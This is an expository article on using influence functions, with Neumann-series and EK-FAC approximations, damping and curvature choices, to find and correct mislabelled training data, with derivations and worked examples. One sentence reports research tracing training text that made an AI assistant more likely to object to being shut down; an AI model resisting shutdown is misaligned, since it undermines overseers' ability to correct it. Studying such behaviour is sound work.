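# Correcting a Trained Model's Training Data with Influence Functions: Neumann Series and EK-FAC

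## What correcting the training data of a finished model involves

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a trained model would have turned out if its training data had been slightly different. They are useful when people find errors in the data after training, because the estimate requires only the finished model and its data, with no retraining. The hard step is multiplying a vector by the inverse of a very large matrix. Two approximations, the Neumann series and EK-FAC, make this step feasible.

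*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes a spam filter trained on 4,147 emails labeled as spam or legitimate. The labels of a random tenth, about 415 emails, were flipped before training. Suppose the owner of such a filter learns of the errors only once it is in use. The filter works, though worse than it should, and nobody has a list of the wrong labels. One person could reread 4,147 emails in a few days, but rereading a training set of several million would be impractical.

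Errors of this kind are common. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) attributes them to developers scraping data from the web and having it labelled by rules of thumb or by non-expert crowd workers, without the budget for quality control. The errors may also be systematic, with annotators mislabelling one group of cases more often than the rest. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) simulated this in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* by relabelling a fifth of the handwritten 9s in a set of digits as 4s. In a second experiment, they changed the labels of a fifth of the chest X-rays that showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative.

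### Parameters, loss, gradient and curvature

A training set is a collection of examples. In classification, each example pairs an input, such as the text of an email, with a label. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Koh and Liang's spam filter is a logistic regression on word counts, so it has roughly one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. A large positive parameter raises the estimated probability of spam when the corresponding word occurs. A neural network also has parameters, arranged in layers and often numbering in the billions.

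The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. It is close to zero when the model gives the recorded label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss over the training set.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training example has its own gradient and so pulls the parameters in its own direction. When training reaches a minimum, these pulls cancel. A wrongly labelled email pulls the parameters in the wrong direction, and removing it moves the minimum.

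How far the parameters move depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. One can picture the average loss as a valley with the parameters at the bottom. A small pull barely moves them toward a steep wall but moves them a long way along a nearly flat floor. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes the curvature in every direction and has one entry for each pair of parameters.

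### Why retraining is too slow for every suspect

The direct way to measure one example's effect on a model is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again, and comparing the two models. Doing this for each of n examples takes n training runs. The comparison is also noisy, because two runs on identical data give different neural networks if they start from different random parameters or see the examples in a different order. That difference can easily be larger than the effect of a single example.

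*LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing model behaviour to training data at scale, used 2,550 training runs to test the effect of removing each of 50 text sequences from a training set of only 1,024. The model was GPT2-small, a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, the experiment trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each left out one sequence. It averaged the results over the seeds even though the full and reduced runs in each comparison shared their starting parameters and data order. Testing all 1,024 sequences this way would take 51,250 runs.

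Retraining on random subsets takes less compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the "datamodels" of Ilyas and colleagues, who train many models on random subsets of the data and then fit a linear regression. The regression predicts a model's output on a test example based on which training examples the model saw, and each coefficient is one training example's influence. According to the survey, this still takes a lot of compute because many models must be trained.

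Retraining a model once on corrected data is often feasible, but it is infeasible to retrain it for every suspect example to find out which ones need correcting.

### Finding, predicting and obtaining the corrected model

"Correcting the training data" covers three jobs, and they ask different things of a method.

Finding means ranking the training examples so that a person can inspect the ones most likely to have caused the problem. The ranking usually starts from a query, which is a test example or behaviour whose dependence on the training data we want to know, such as a legitimate email that the filter blocks. A rough ranking is enough, because a person checks each flagged label and a false alarm wastes only a minute.

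Predicting means estimating how the model's output on the query would change if the flagged examples were absent or had other labels. Ranking the examples is not enough for this, because the estimate needs the right sign and roughly the right size, usually for a batch of examples together.

To get the corrected model's parameters, one can retrain on the repaired data or adjust the existing weights by the change estimated with influence functions.

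A method can do one of these jobs without the others. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) find mislabelled medical images without an influence function. They model how each class is distributed in a network's internal features and test whether an image fits its label. In one example, they then fine-tuned a network on the corrected data and cut its test-set errors by 33.8%, without first predicting the effect of the correction.

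"The most influential example" has a definite meaning only once one has specified the behaviour to measure, the change to the data and the training that follows the change. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared measures of influence in a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a model simple enough that they could compute the relevant quantities accurately instead of estimating them. They ranked the training examples by the effect of removing each one and again by the effect of giving each one extra weight, and the two rankings diverged as the extra weight changed. The ranking by the effect of a single training step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from the inverse Hessian, which describes the effect once the model has settled at a new minimum. Approximation error cannot explain these disagreements, which arise because the methods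 measure different effects.

An influence function describes an infinitesimal change in one example's weight, followed by re-optimisation close to the present parameters, whereas leave-one-out retraining removes the example completely and trains again. Using influence functions to predict the result of retraining assumes that the two give similar results. This is often true for logistic regression, but it needs checking for large neural networks.

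### From robust statistics to neural networks

The idea predates its use in machine learning. Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) uses the first derivative of an estimator, which is any rule that turns data into a number, to study how the estimator responds to small changes in the data. For example, a single extreme observation can shift the ordinary mean arbitrarily far, but it has a limited effect on a trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values.

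Statisticians then used the derivative in regression to check whether a handful of observations were determining the fitted line. Cook and Weisberg wrote a book on the subject, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), which Koh and Liang cite for the formula they start from. The data sets of the time were tiny. A 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg used 24 observations and 10 parameters, and an exact answer is easy to compute with a ten-by-ten matrix.

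Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017 by showing that one could estimate influence from gradients and Hessian-vector products, without forming the full Hessian. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in any earlier application they knew of had 300 million. In one case, they searched the training text for passages that had made an AI assistant more likely to give a reply objecting to being shut down.

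### The influence score

For one training example and one query, the influence score is a product of three factors. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\text{influence score} = \nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

where θ stands for the trained parameters, f for the output measured on the query (say, the loss on the blocked email), L(z, θ) for the loss on the training example z, and H for the Hessian. Divided by the number of training examples, the score estimates how much f would change if z were removed. The next section derives this and sorts out the signs, which differ from paper to paper.

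The factor on the right, the training gradient, is the example's pull on the parameters. In logistic regression, its size is the size of the input multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the label opposite the recorded one. If an email is labelled "legitimate" and the filter gives a 95% probability of spam, the multiplier is 0.95. If the filter instead gives the recorded label a 99% probability, the multiplier is 0.01. Mislabelled examples therefore tend to have large gradients, unless the model has memorised them.

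The inverse Hessian turns the pull into a movement of the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. Curvature is high in directions where moving the parameters would raise the loss on many other examples, and the inverse shrinks the movement there. It enlarges the movement in directions where the loss on the other examples would barely change. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and both gradients equal 1 in each direction. The first parameter contributes 0.1 to the score and the second contributes 10. Almost all of the score comes from the low-curvature direction, which is why errors in small curvatures later distort the score so much.

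The query gradient, on the left, converts the change in the parameters into a change in the measured output. A training example can shift the parameters considerably and still have a score near zero if it shifts them in directions that don't affect that output.

Koh and Liang tested whether every part of the formula is necessary. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, chose a test image of a 7, and recomputed the scores with parts of the formula missing. Without the weighting by training loss, many images with almost no influence received high scores. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful. But many of the harmful images were 7s, so anyone using the shortened formula to find bad examples would have missed them.

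### Why direct inversion fails

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries. Building it from n examples takes on the order of np² operations, and standard inversion takes on the order of p³ more. The table shows the storage and computing time required for some model sizes in this literature, assuming four bytes per entry and a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, and ignoring constant factors.

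| Model | Parameters | Storage for the Hessian | Operations to invert it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's ten-digit logistic regression | 7,840 | 250 megabytes | 5 × 10¹¹ | well under a second |
| A network with one million parameters | 1,000,000 | 4 terabytes | 10¹⁸ | about 3 hours |
| Jørgensen and colleagues' X-ray network | 11 million | 480 terabytes | 1.3 × 10²¹ | about 5 months |
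| Grosse and colleagues' largest language model | 52 billion | 11 billion terabytes | 1.4 × 10³² | about 45 billion years |

For a model with one million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, memory is a tighter limit than computing time. The parameters occupy four megabytes, but their Hessian occupies four terabytes. Because the Hessian is symmetric, only half of it needs to be stored, but that half still takes two terabytes. Jørgensen and colleagues, whose network had 11 million parameters, computed the Hessian only for the last layer and so treated all earlier layers as fixed.

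The score requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and one gradient, not the inverse itself. This inverse-Hessian-vector product is a list of p numbers, the same length as the gradient. If one computes it for the query first, one can reuse it for every training example, and each score then takes only one training gradient and one dot product. The blocked email therefore requires one difficult inverse-Hessian-vector product and 4,147 easy gradient and dot-product calculations.

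The Neumann series expresses the inverse as an infinite sum of matrix powers, just as 1/a equals 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … for a number a between 0 and 2. Each multiplication by the curvature matrix therefore brings the result closer to the product of the inverse and a vector, and the matrix never has to be stored in memory. LiSSA, the version that Koh and Liang used, stops after a finite number of steps, but it can need thousands of them. It estimates the curvature at each step from a small sample of the data.

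EK-FAC replaces the curvature matrix with an approximation that takes much less computation to invert. It treats each layer of the network separately, builds the layer's block from two small matrices, and corrects the block's eigenvalues using measurements from the data. The approximation introduces a bias, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that there is no simple way to make EK-FAC more accurate by spending more computation on it.

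## How to write the estimate for a removed or relabelled example

A fully trained model is at the minimum of its training loss, where the gradient is zero. From this we can derive which gradient to use for a removed email and which for a relabelled one, what to divide the inverse-Hessian-vector product by, and whether to add the result to the parameters or subtract it. These choices don't depend on whether the product is computed with the Neumann series or EK-FAC.

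### Deriving the change in the parameters

Let R be the average loss over the n training examples and θ the parameters that minimise it. Each example has weight 1/n in R. Suppose one example z now gets an extra weight ε, so that training minimises R + εL(z) instead. The minimum moves from θ to θ + Δ, and the gradient of the new objective is zero there:

$$\nabla R(\theta+\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta+\Delta) = 0$$

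If Δ is small, each gradient at θ + Δ is approximately its value at θ plus the curvature multiplied by Δ. Zhu and Cangelosi carry out this expansion in an appendix and arrive at

$$\big[\nabla R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta)\big] + \big[H + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z,\theta)\big]\,\Delta \approx 0$$

where H is the Hessian of R and ∇²L(z, θ) is the Hessian of the loss on z alone. Two terms drop out. The first, ∇R(θ), is zero because training has reached the minimum. The second, ε∇²L(z, θ)Δ, is a product of two small quantities and so much smaller than the rest. That leaves Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

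Removing z takes its weight from 1/n to zero, so ε = −1/n and the two minus signs cancel:

$$\theta_{\text{removed}} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The term has a plus sign because z was pulling the parameters in the direction of −∇L(z, θ), and removing z moves them back.

Relabelling takes the weight 1/n away from z and gives it to z′, which has the same input and the corrected label. The first change contributes +(1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) and the second contributes −(1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z′, θ). Together they give

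$$\theta_{\text{relabelled}} \approx \theta - \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z',\theta) - \nabla L(z,\theta)\big)$$

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) derive this update in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* to repair models trained on poisoned labels or private data. Their z′ may also differ from z in its input, for example when a random number replaces a credit card number in the training text. Their formula has no 1/n because they sum the losses instead of averaging them. The Hessian of the sum is n times the Hessian of the average, so the two versions give the same parameters. Using the formula from one convention with a Hessian computed under the other makes the update wrong by a factor of n.

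In logistic regression, the estimates for removing and relabelling an example can differ a lot when the model fits the wrong label closely. The filter gives the earlier email, labelled "legitimate", a 95% probability of spam. With x for the email's word counts, the gradient is 0.95x under that label and −0.05x under the label "spam". Removal therefore moves the parameters by 0.95 H⁻¹x/n, and relabelling moves them by nearly the same amount, H⁻¹x/n. If the filter has memorised the wrong label and gives only a 1% probability of spam, the estimate for removal shrinks to 0.01 H⁻¹x/n. The estimate for relabelling is still H⁻¹x/n, because the predicted probability cancels in the difference between the two gradients.

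### The effect on a query, and its sign

The chain rule turns a change in the parameters into a change in the output f measured on the query:

$$f(\theta+\Delta) - f(\theta) \approx \nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\Delta$$

Substituting the removal formula gives the influence score of z, divided by n. Substituting the relabelling formula gives the score of z minus the score of z′, with the difference divided by n.

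With this sign, a positive score means that removing the example would raise f. If f is the loss on the query, examples with positive scores help the model on that query and those with negative scores harm it. Zhu and Cangelosi use the opposite sign because they measure the effect of giving an example more weight, so their positive scores mark the harmful examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) point out in a footnote to *Rescaled Influence Functions* that both conventions are common. Someone who mixes them up will send the most helpful examples for label checking instead of the most harmful ones.

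### A worked example with five labels

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θ for every example. The loss on an example with label y is ½(θ − y)². The five training labels are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and the 6 is a typing error for 1.

The average loss is lowest at the mean of the labels, so θ = 2. The gradient on each example is θ − y, which is 1 for each of the four correct labels and −4 for the wrong one. These gradients add up to zero because θ minimizes the average loss. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so H = 1.

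If the 6 is removed, the remaining labels are all 1 and retraining gives θ = 1.0. The estimate is

$$2 + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot 1\cdot(-4) = 1.2$$

which has the right direction but covers only 0.8 of the true distance of 1.0.

If the 6 is relabelled as 1, retraining again gives θ = 1.0. The gradient under the new label is 2 − 1 = 1, so the estimate is

$$2 - \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot 1\cdot\big(1-(-4)\big) = 1.0$$

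which is exact.

Let f be the loss on a query, here a test example with label 1. At θ = 2, this loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The wrong label has a score of 1 · 1 · (−4) = −4, so it is harmful, and each of the correct labels has a score of +1. The estimated change in the query loss is −0.8 for removal and −1.0 for relabelling, but the loss can fall by at most 0.5 because it cannot go below zero. The chain rule treats the quadratic loss as linear, so it adds an error even when the parameter estimate is exact. Computing the new parameters and measuring the query loss at them avoids this error, and gives losses of 0.02 for removal and 0 for relabelling. However, this requires running the model again for every change to the data, which the influence score avoids.

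### Why the estimate for removal falls short

Removing an example takes away its contribution to the curvature as well as its pull on the parameter. In the five-label case, each label contributes a fifth of the curvature of the average loss. Removing one label while keeping the other weights at one fifth lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.8. The same pull of −0.8 then moves the parameter by −0.8/0.8 = −1.0, which is the true change.

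The missing curvature is the term ε∇²L(z, θ)Δ, dropped in the derivation. If one keeps it, the formula for removal becomes

$$\theta_{\text{removed}} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{n}\Big(H - \frac{1}{n}\nabla^2 L(z,\theta)\Big)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

This is a Newton step on the reduced data set. It approximates the loss with a parabola that has the same slope and curvature at the current parameters, then moves to the parabola's minimum. If the loss is quadratic, the step lands exactly on the retrained parameters, as Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*. But each set of removed examples requires inverting a different curvature matrix (the Hessian), whereas the influence estimate uses one inverse for all sets. The leave-one-out formula in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) also contains the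 Hessian without the removed example.

For simple models, there is a cheap correction. *Rescaled Influence Functions* divides the estimated parameter change for each example by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a measure of its share of the curvature. In the five-label case h = 1/5, and −0.8/(1 − 1/5) = −1.0. For logistic regression, the leverage is

$$h = \hat y\,(1-\hat y)\; x^{\top} H_{\text{sum}}^{-1}\, x$$

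where ŷ is the predicted probability and H_sum is the Hessian of the summed loss.

Leverage also indicates when the correction matters. In logistic regression without a penalty on large parameters, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average is 0.001, which is too small for the correction to matter. The spam data that Rubinstein and Hopkins use has 3,294 word features and 4,137 emails, so the average would be about 0.8. For an email with that leverage, the plain estimate would be only a fifth of the Newton step. Rubinstein and Hopkins apply a mild penalty on large parameters, which reduces the leverage because the penalty's curvature remains when an example is removed.

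Their experiments fit this account. They trained logistic regressions on five data sets of images, emails and sounds, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and refitted the models. The plain estimates were typically smaller than the true effect, while the rescaled ones were close to it. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish images with 2,048 features each, the plain estimate became accurate only under a strong penalty. In another test, they added one mislabelled test image, such as a car labelled "truck", to the training set and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that image. The plain estimate again tended to be too small. This is a problem for correcting labels because the shortfall is largest for unusual examples that the model fits with almost no support from other examples.

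In their other paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove how fast the errors shrink for logistic regression on random Gaussian inputs, with d parameters and n examples, where n is much larger than d². When one random example is removed, the Newton step has an error of about d/n², up to logarithmic factors, and the influence estimate differs from the Newton step by about d^{3/2}/n². The removal moves the parameters by about √d/n, so the relative error of the influence estimate is about d/n, the same as the average leverage.

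### Why relabelling leaves the curvature alone

Under squared loss, the second derivative is 1 for any label, so changing the 6 to a 1 changes the gradient but not the curvature. The relabelling estimate therefore needs no correction for a change in curvature.

The same is true of the standard linear classifier, which has a vector of parameters w_c for each class c. It computes the products w_c·x and turns them into probabilities p_c with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The loss for an example with label y is

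$$L = \log\sum_{c} e^{\,w_c\cdot x} \;-\; w_y\cdot x$$

The label appears only in the last term. That term is linear in the parameters, so it vanishes when one differentiates twice. The block of the Hessian for classes c and d is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_c\,\partial w_d} = p_c\,(\delta_{cd} - p_d)\; x x^{\top}$$

where δ_cd is 1 if c and d are the same class and 0 otherwise. It contains the input and the predicted probabilities but no label. The average loss therefore has the same Hessian at θ before and after the correction, and the relabelling formula is a full Newton step on the corrected data.

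A Newton step is exact only if the curvature stays constant during the step, and in a softmax classifier the curvature changes as the probabilities change. Consider a filter with a single parameter that gives every email the same probability of spam. Two of its five training emails are labelled spam, so the probability is 0.4. If one of them is relabelled as legitimate, retraining gives a probability of 0.2, and the influence estimate gives 0.225. If that email is removed instead, retraining gives 0.25, the influence estimate gives 0.288, and a Newton step with the reduced curvature gives 0.263.

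In a network with hidden layers, the Hessian depends on the label through a term that multiplies the output error by the second derivatives of the network's outputs. The Gauss-Newton matrix omits this term, so for softmax classifiers it does not depend on the labels.

### A sign error in a published formula

Zhu and Cangelosi end their paper with two updates for repairing a model. Their removal update agrees with the one derived above. For relabelling they print

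$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(\tilde z,\theta) - \nabla L(z,\theta)\big)$$

where z̃ is the example with its label repaired. The plus sign should be a minus, as it is in Warnecke and colleagues' version. In the five-label example, the printed formula gives

$$2 + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\big(1-(-4)\big) = 3$$

The label was corrected from 6 to 1, but the update moved the parameter from 2 to 3, where retraining would have put it if the label had been changed from 6 to 11.

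The formula also contradicts the removal update above it. Removing z is the same as replacing it with an example that has no gradient, but setting ∇L(z̃, θ) to zero in the relabelling formula gives θ − (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), which is the removal update with its sign reversed. The error may have come from substituting the difference of gradients into the removal formula without reversing their order. Each label corrected with this formula will make the model worse. The error doesn't affect the paper's results, because Zhu and Cangelosi present the update as future work and don't use it in their experiments.

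After a small correction for a relabelled example, the loss on the new label minus the loss on the old label should fall. If it rises, the update has the wrong sign. To first order, the correct update changes this difference by −(1/n)gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient under the new label minus the gradient under the old one. This change is negative whenever H has only positive eigenvalues and g is not zero.

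### What the formulas assume

The derivation relies on three assumptions.

The average loss must be strictly convex, with a Hessian H whose eigenvalues are all positive at the minimum. The loss then has only one minimum, so "the retrained model" is well defined, and H is invertible. Zhu and Cangelosi, and Warnecke and colleagues, both assume this and that the loss is twice differentiable. Earlier proofs that a Newton step comes close to the retrained model required a minimum amount of curvature for all possible parameters, which even logistic regression often lacks. Rubinstein and Hopkins require this much curvature only near the step, provided the curvature there does not change too quickly. If the loss has several minima, their result guarantees only that the step ends near one of them, which may not be the one that retraining would find.

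Training must also have converged, because the derivation sets ∇R(θ) to zero. Suppose training in the five-label example had stopped early, at θ = 2.5. The relabelling formula would give 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, but the minimum on the corrected data is 1.0. The estimated change of −1.0 is still right, because squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the 0.5 error from stopping early remains in the corrected model.

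The change must be small enough for the first-order expansion to be accurate. A weight of 1/n is small in a large data set, but an example with high leverage can still change the parameters substantially, and removing many examples at once makes the expansion even less reliable.

Large neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions. Training often stops before reaching a minimum, and the Hessian at the stopping point can have zero or negative eigenvalues, so in practice people invert a modified matrix instead.

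## Which curvature matrix to invert, and how much damping to add

Influence functions for neural networks usually replace the Hessian with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which ignores the network's own curvature, and λ is a small positive number. This matrix is invertible, but using it in place of the Hessian changes what the influence function estimates.

### What goes wrong with the true Hessian

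A small example network has two layers with one parameter each. It multiplies its input by w₁, applies a ReLU (a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero), and multiplies the result by w₂. The only training example has input 1 and label 1. When both parameters are positive, the squared training loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

This loss is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1, so the parameters 1 and 1 fit as well as 2 and ½. The minima form a curve, and the loss has no curvature along it. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, all four entries of the Hessian are 1 and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so it has no inverse. Large networks usually have many such flat directions because they have more parameters than they need to fit the data. Eigenvalues close to zero also cause trouble, because if an eigenvalue is 10⁻⁶, the inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient in that direction, including any noise, by a million.

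Negative eigenvalues can appear when people stop training early, which Grosse and colleagues note they do to save computation and to avoid overfitting. Suppose training stops at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, where the output is 0.25. The Hessian is then

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25. The gradient is −0.375 for both parameters, which is exactly the direction of the negative eigenvalue. Giving the example an extra weight of 0.01 should move the output towards 1. Instead, the influence formula lowers both parameters from 0.5 to 0.485, and the output falls to 0.235. A negative eigenvalue reverses the sign of its direction's contribution to the influence score, so a harmful example can come out as helpful.

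### Splitting the Hessian into G and a residual

Let uᵢ be the network's outputs for example i, Jᵢ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and ℓᵢ the loss as a function of the outputs. Differentiating twice with the chain rule gives

$$H = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i J_i^{\top}\,(\nabla_u^2 \ell_i)\,J_i}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial u_{ik}}\,\nabla_\theta^2 u_{ik}}_{R}$$

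G contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. The residual R contains the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters, weighted by the output errors. Dropping R means treating the network as linear in its parameters near their current values. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, G has no negative eigenvalues.

In the two-parameter network, every entry of G is 0.25, and its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0. The gradient lies along the direction with eigenvalue 0.5, so the extra weight raises both parameters to 0.5075 and the output to 0.258. The change now has the right sign, but G still has a zero eigenvalue.

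In this example, R is zero on the diagonal and −0.75, the output error, everywhere else. Hong and colleagues explain that the zeros are general for ReLU networks. With the other layers fixed, the output is piecewise linear in any one layer's parameters, so H and G have identical blocks within each layer. The blocks that link different layers can differ, as −0.5 and 0.25 do here. EK-FAC treats each layer separately, so it loses nothing within a layer by starting from G, but it discards the links between layers.

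The residual R also becomes small when the network fits nearly every example, because the output errors in R approach zero. This argument works best for squared loss, where the output curvature in G stays at 1. Under cross-entropy, the output curvature shrinks about as fast as the errors, so a good fit does not by itself make R small relative to G. Wrong labels that the network has not memorised also leave large errors, so R may matter in the data sets that most need correcting. If the initialisation is suitable and the learning rate is small, R can be negligible throughout training in very wide networks, because their outputs stay almost linear in the parameters. Hong and colleagues found that replacing H with G reduced accuracy most early in training.

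For the usual regression and classification losses, G equals the Fisher information matrix, so one can estimate it from ordinary gradients. For each input, one draws a label from the model's own predicted probabilities, computes the gradient g for that label, and averages ggᵀ. In a softmax classifier with predicted probabilities p and a drawn label ŷ written as a one-hot vector, the gradient is Jᵀ(p − ŷ). Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that averaging (p − ŷ)(p − ŷ)ᵀ over the drawn labels gives diag(p) − ppᵀ, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs.

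The empirical Fisher matrix uses the recorded labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions, which matters when some recorded labels are wrong. For example, the spam filter considers the email labeled "legitimate" 95% likely to be spam. Before averaging, this email contributes 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 times xxᵀ to G, but 0.95² = 0.9025 times xxᵀ to the empirical Fisher matrix. The wrong label makes the email's contribution to the curvature 19 times as large, so inverting the matrix shrinks the email's estimated influence.

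### What damping does to steep and flat directions

Adding λ to the diagonal of G raises every eigenvalue by λ. In a direction with curvature σ, the inverse then multiplies the gradient by 1/(σ + λ) instead of 1/σ.

| Curvature σ | No damping | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (steep) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0999 | 0.0909 |
| 0.001 (nearly flat) | 1,000 | 909 | 90.9 | 0.999 |
| 0 (flat) | undefined | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

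A damping of 0.01 hardly affects the steep direction, but it reduces the multiplier in the nearly flat one by a factor of 11. Any positive λ makes G invertible. Damping the true Hessian requires a λ larger than the magnitude of its most negative eigenvalue, which is 0.25 in the two-parameter network. If λ is only slightly larger, the sum of λ and that eigenvalue is close to zero, and the multiplier in that direction becomes very large.

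An alternative is a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions of very low curvature. Hong and colleagues used one with a cutoff of 10⁻⁴ and no damping. The method needs all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which limits it to small networks. The cutoff is also abrupt, since the multiplier drops from nearly 10,000 to zero as a direction's curvature falls below 10⁻⁴.

Replacing or damping H does not change the relationship between the removal and relabelling estimates. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) prove in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* that, for squared and logistic loss, the influence of an example's weight equals the influence of its label multiplied by the example's output error. This holds for any invertible matrix, provided both estimates use the same one. The removal estimate for a memorised wrong label therefore stays small relative to the relabelling estimate,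 whatever the value of λ.

### How to choose λ

Many experiments use a conventional value for λ. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) used 0.001 for most of its networks and 0.01 for a small language model. These values assume that the loss is averaged over the n training examples. If the loss is summed, λ must be n times larger.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues took their damping value, λ, from SOURCE, a method that approximates the whole training run. There, K training steps with learning rate η have roughly the same effect as a damping of 1/(ηK), so a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 steps would give λ = 0.001. A limited number of steps cannot move the parameters far along a nearly flat direction, so the estimated change along it should also be small.

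Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tested how much the choice of damping λ matters. They scored estimates with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. For one version of influence functions, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. As λ increased, the LDS often rose to a single peak and then fell, but the best settings differed between data sets and models. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports less sensitivity in two small image classifiers, where the accuracy of plain influence estimates changed only somewhat for λ between 0.005 and 0.1. That range is much narrower than the one in the 2025 study and lies around the usual default of 0.01.

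Tuning λ against the LDS can require retraining the model hundreds or thousands of times, so Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a rule for choosing λ without retraining. They derive it for the empirical Fisher matrix and report that it works for several related methods.

If λ is too small, nearly flat directions dominate the scores and iterative methods converge slowly. As λ grows, G matters less. The inverse approaches the identity matrix divided by λ, and the ranking approaches one by plain gradient similarity, the limit that *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes. Koh and Liang's test without the inverse Hessian is an example. Moderately large values of λ can also hurt. When Wang, Nguyen and colleagues kept only the high-curvature directions, the LDS fell substantially, so the flat directions evidently carry useful information as well as noise.

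Damping can also distort comparisons between methods. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradients, another iterative method. Bae and colleagues found that the difference arose because the software used a different damping strength for each method. Stopping a Neumann series early also adds damping, so the total may exceed the λ in the settings.

### Why damped estimates differ from retraining

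Bae and colleagues examined why influence estimates for neural networks often disagree with leave-one-out retraining. They started with full retraining and changed the procedure one step at a time until it matched the influence estimate. They did this for 20 randomly chosen training examples per network. The table lists the steps and the average distance between the networks' outputs before and after each one.

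| Gap or error | Change in the procedure | Fully connected network, clothing images | ResNet-20, handwritten digits | Small transformer, English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Start from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones | 2.97 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity | Add a penalty for moving the parameters, which is the effect of damping | 0.39 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence | Replace the training loss with one that the present parameters already minimise | 0.41 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
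| Linearisation | Treat the outputs as linear and the loss as quadratic | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 5.0 |
| Solver | Approximate the inverse-Hessian-vector product with LiSSA | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, all five distances were zero to three decimal places. In the neural networks, the errors from linearisation and LiSSA were small compared with the rest, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the procedures, which a better algorithm for the inverse would not remove.

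Increasing the damping λ reduces the linearisation and solver errors, but it also widens the proximity gap, moving the quantity being estimated further from the result of retraining.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The warm start, the penalty and the replacement loss together define the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With θ for the present parameters and θ′ for the new ones, it is the θ′ that minimises

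$$\frac1n\sum_i D_i(u_i',u_i) \;+\; \varepsilon\,L(z,\theta') \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

where uᵢ and uᵢ′ are the old and new outputs for example i, and ε = −1/n for a removal. The function Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence of the loss:

$$D_i(u',u) = \ell_i(u') - \ell_i(u) - \nabla\ell_i(u)^{\top}(u'-u)$$

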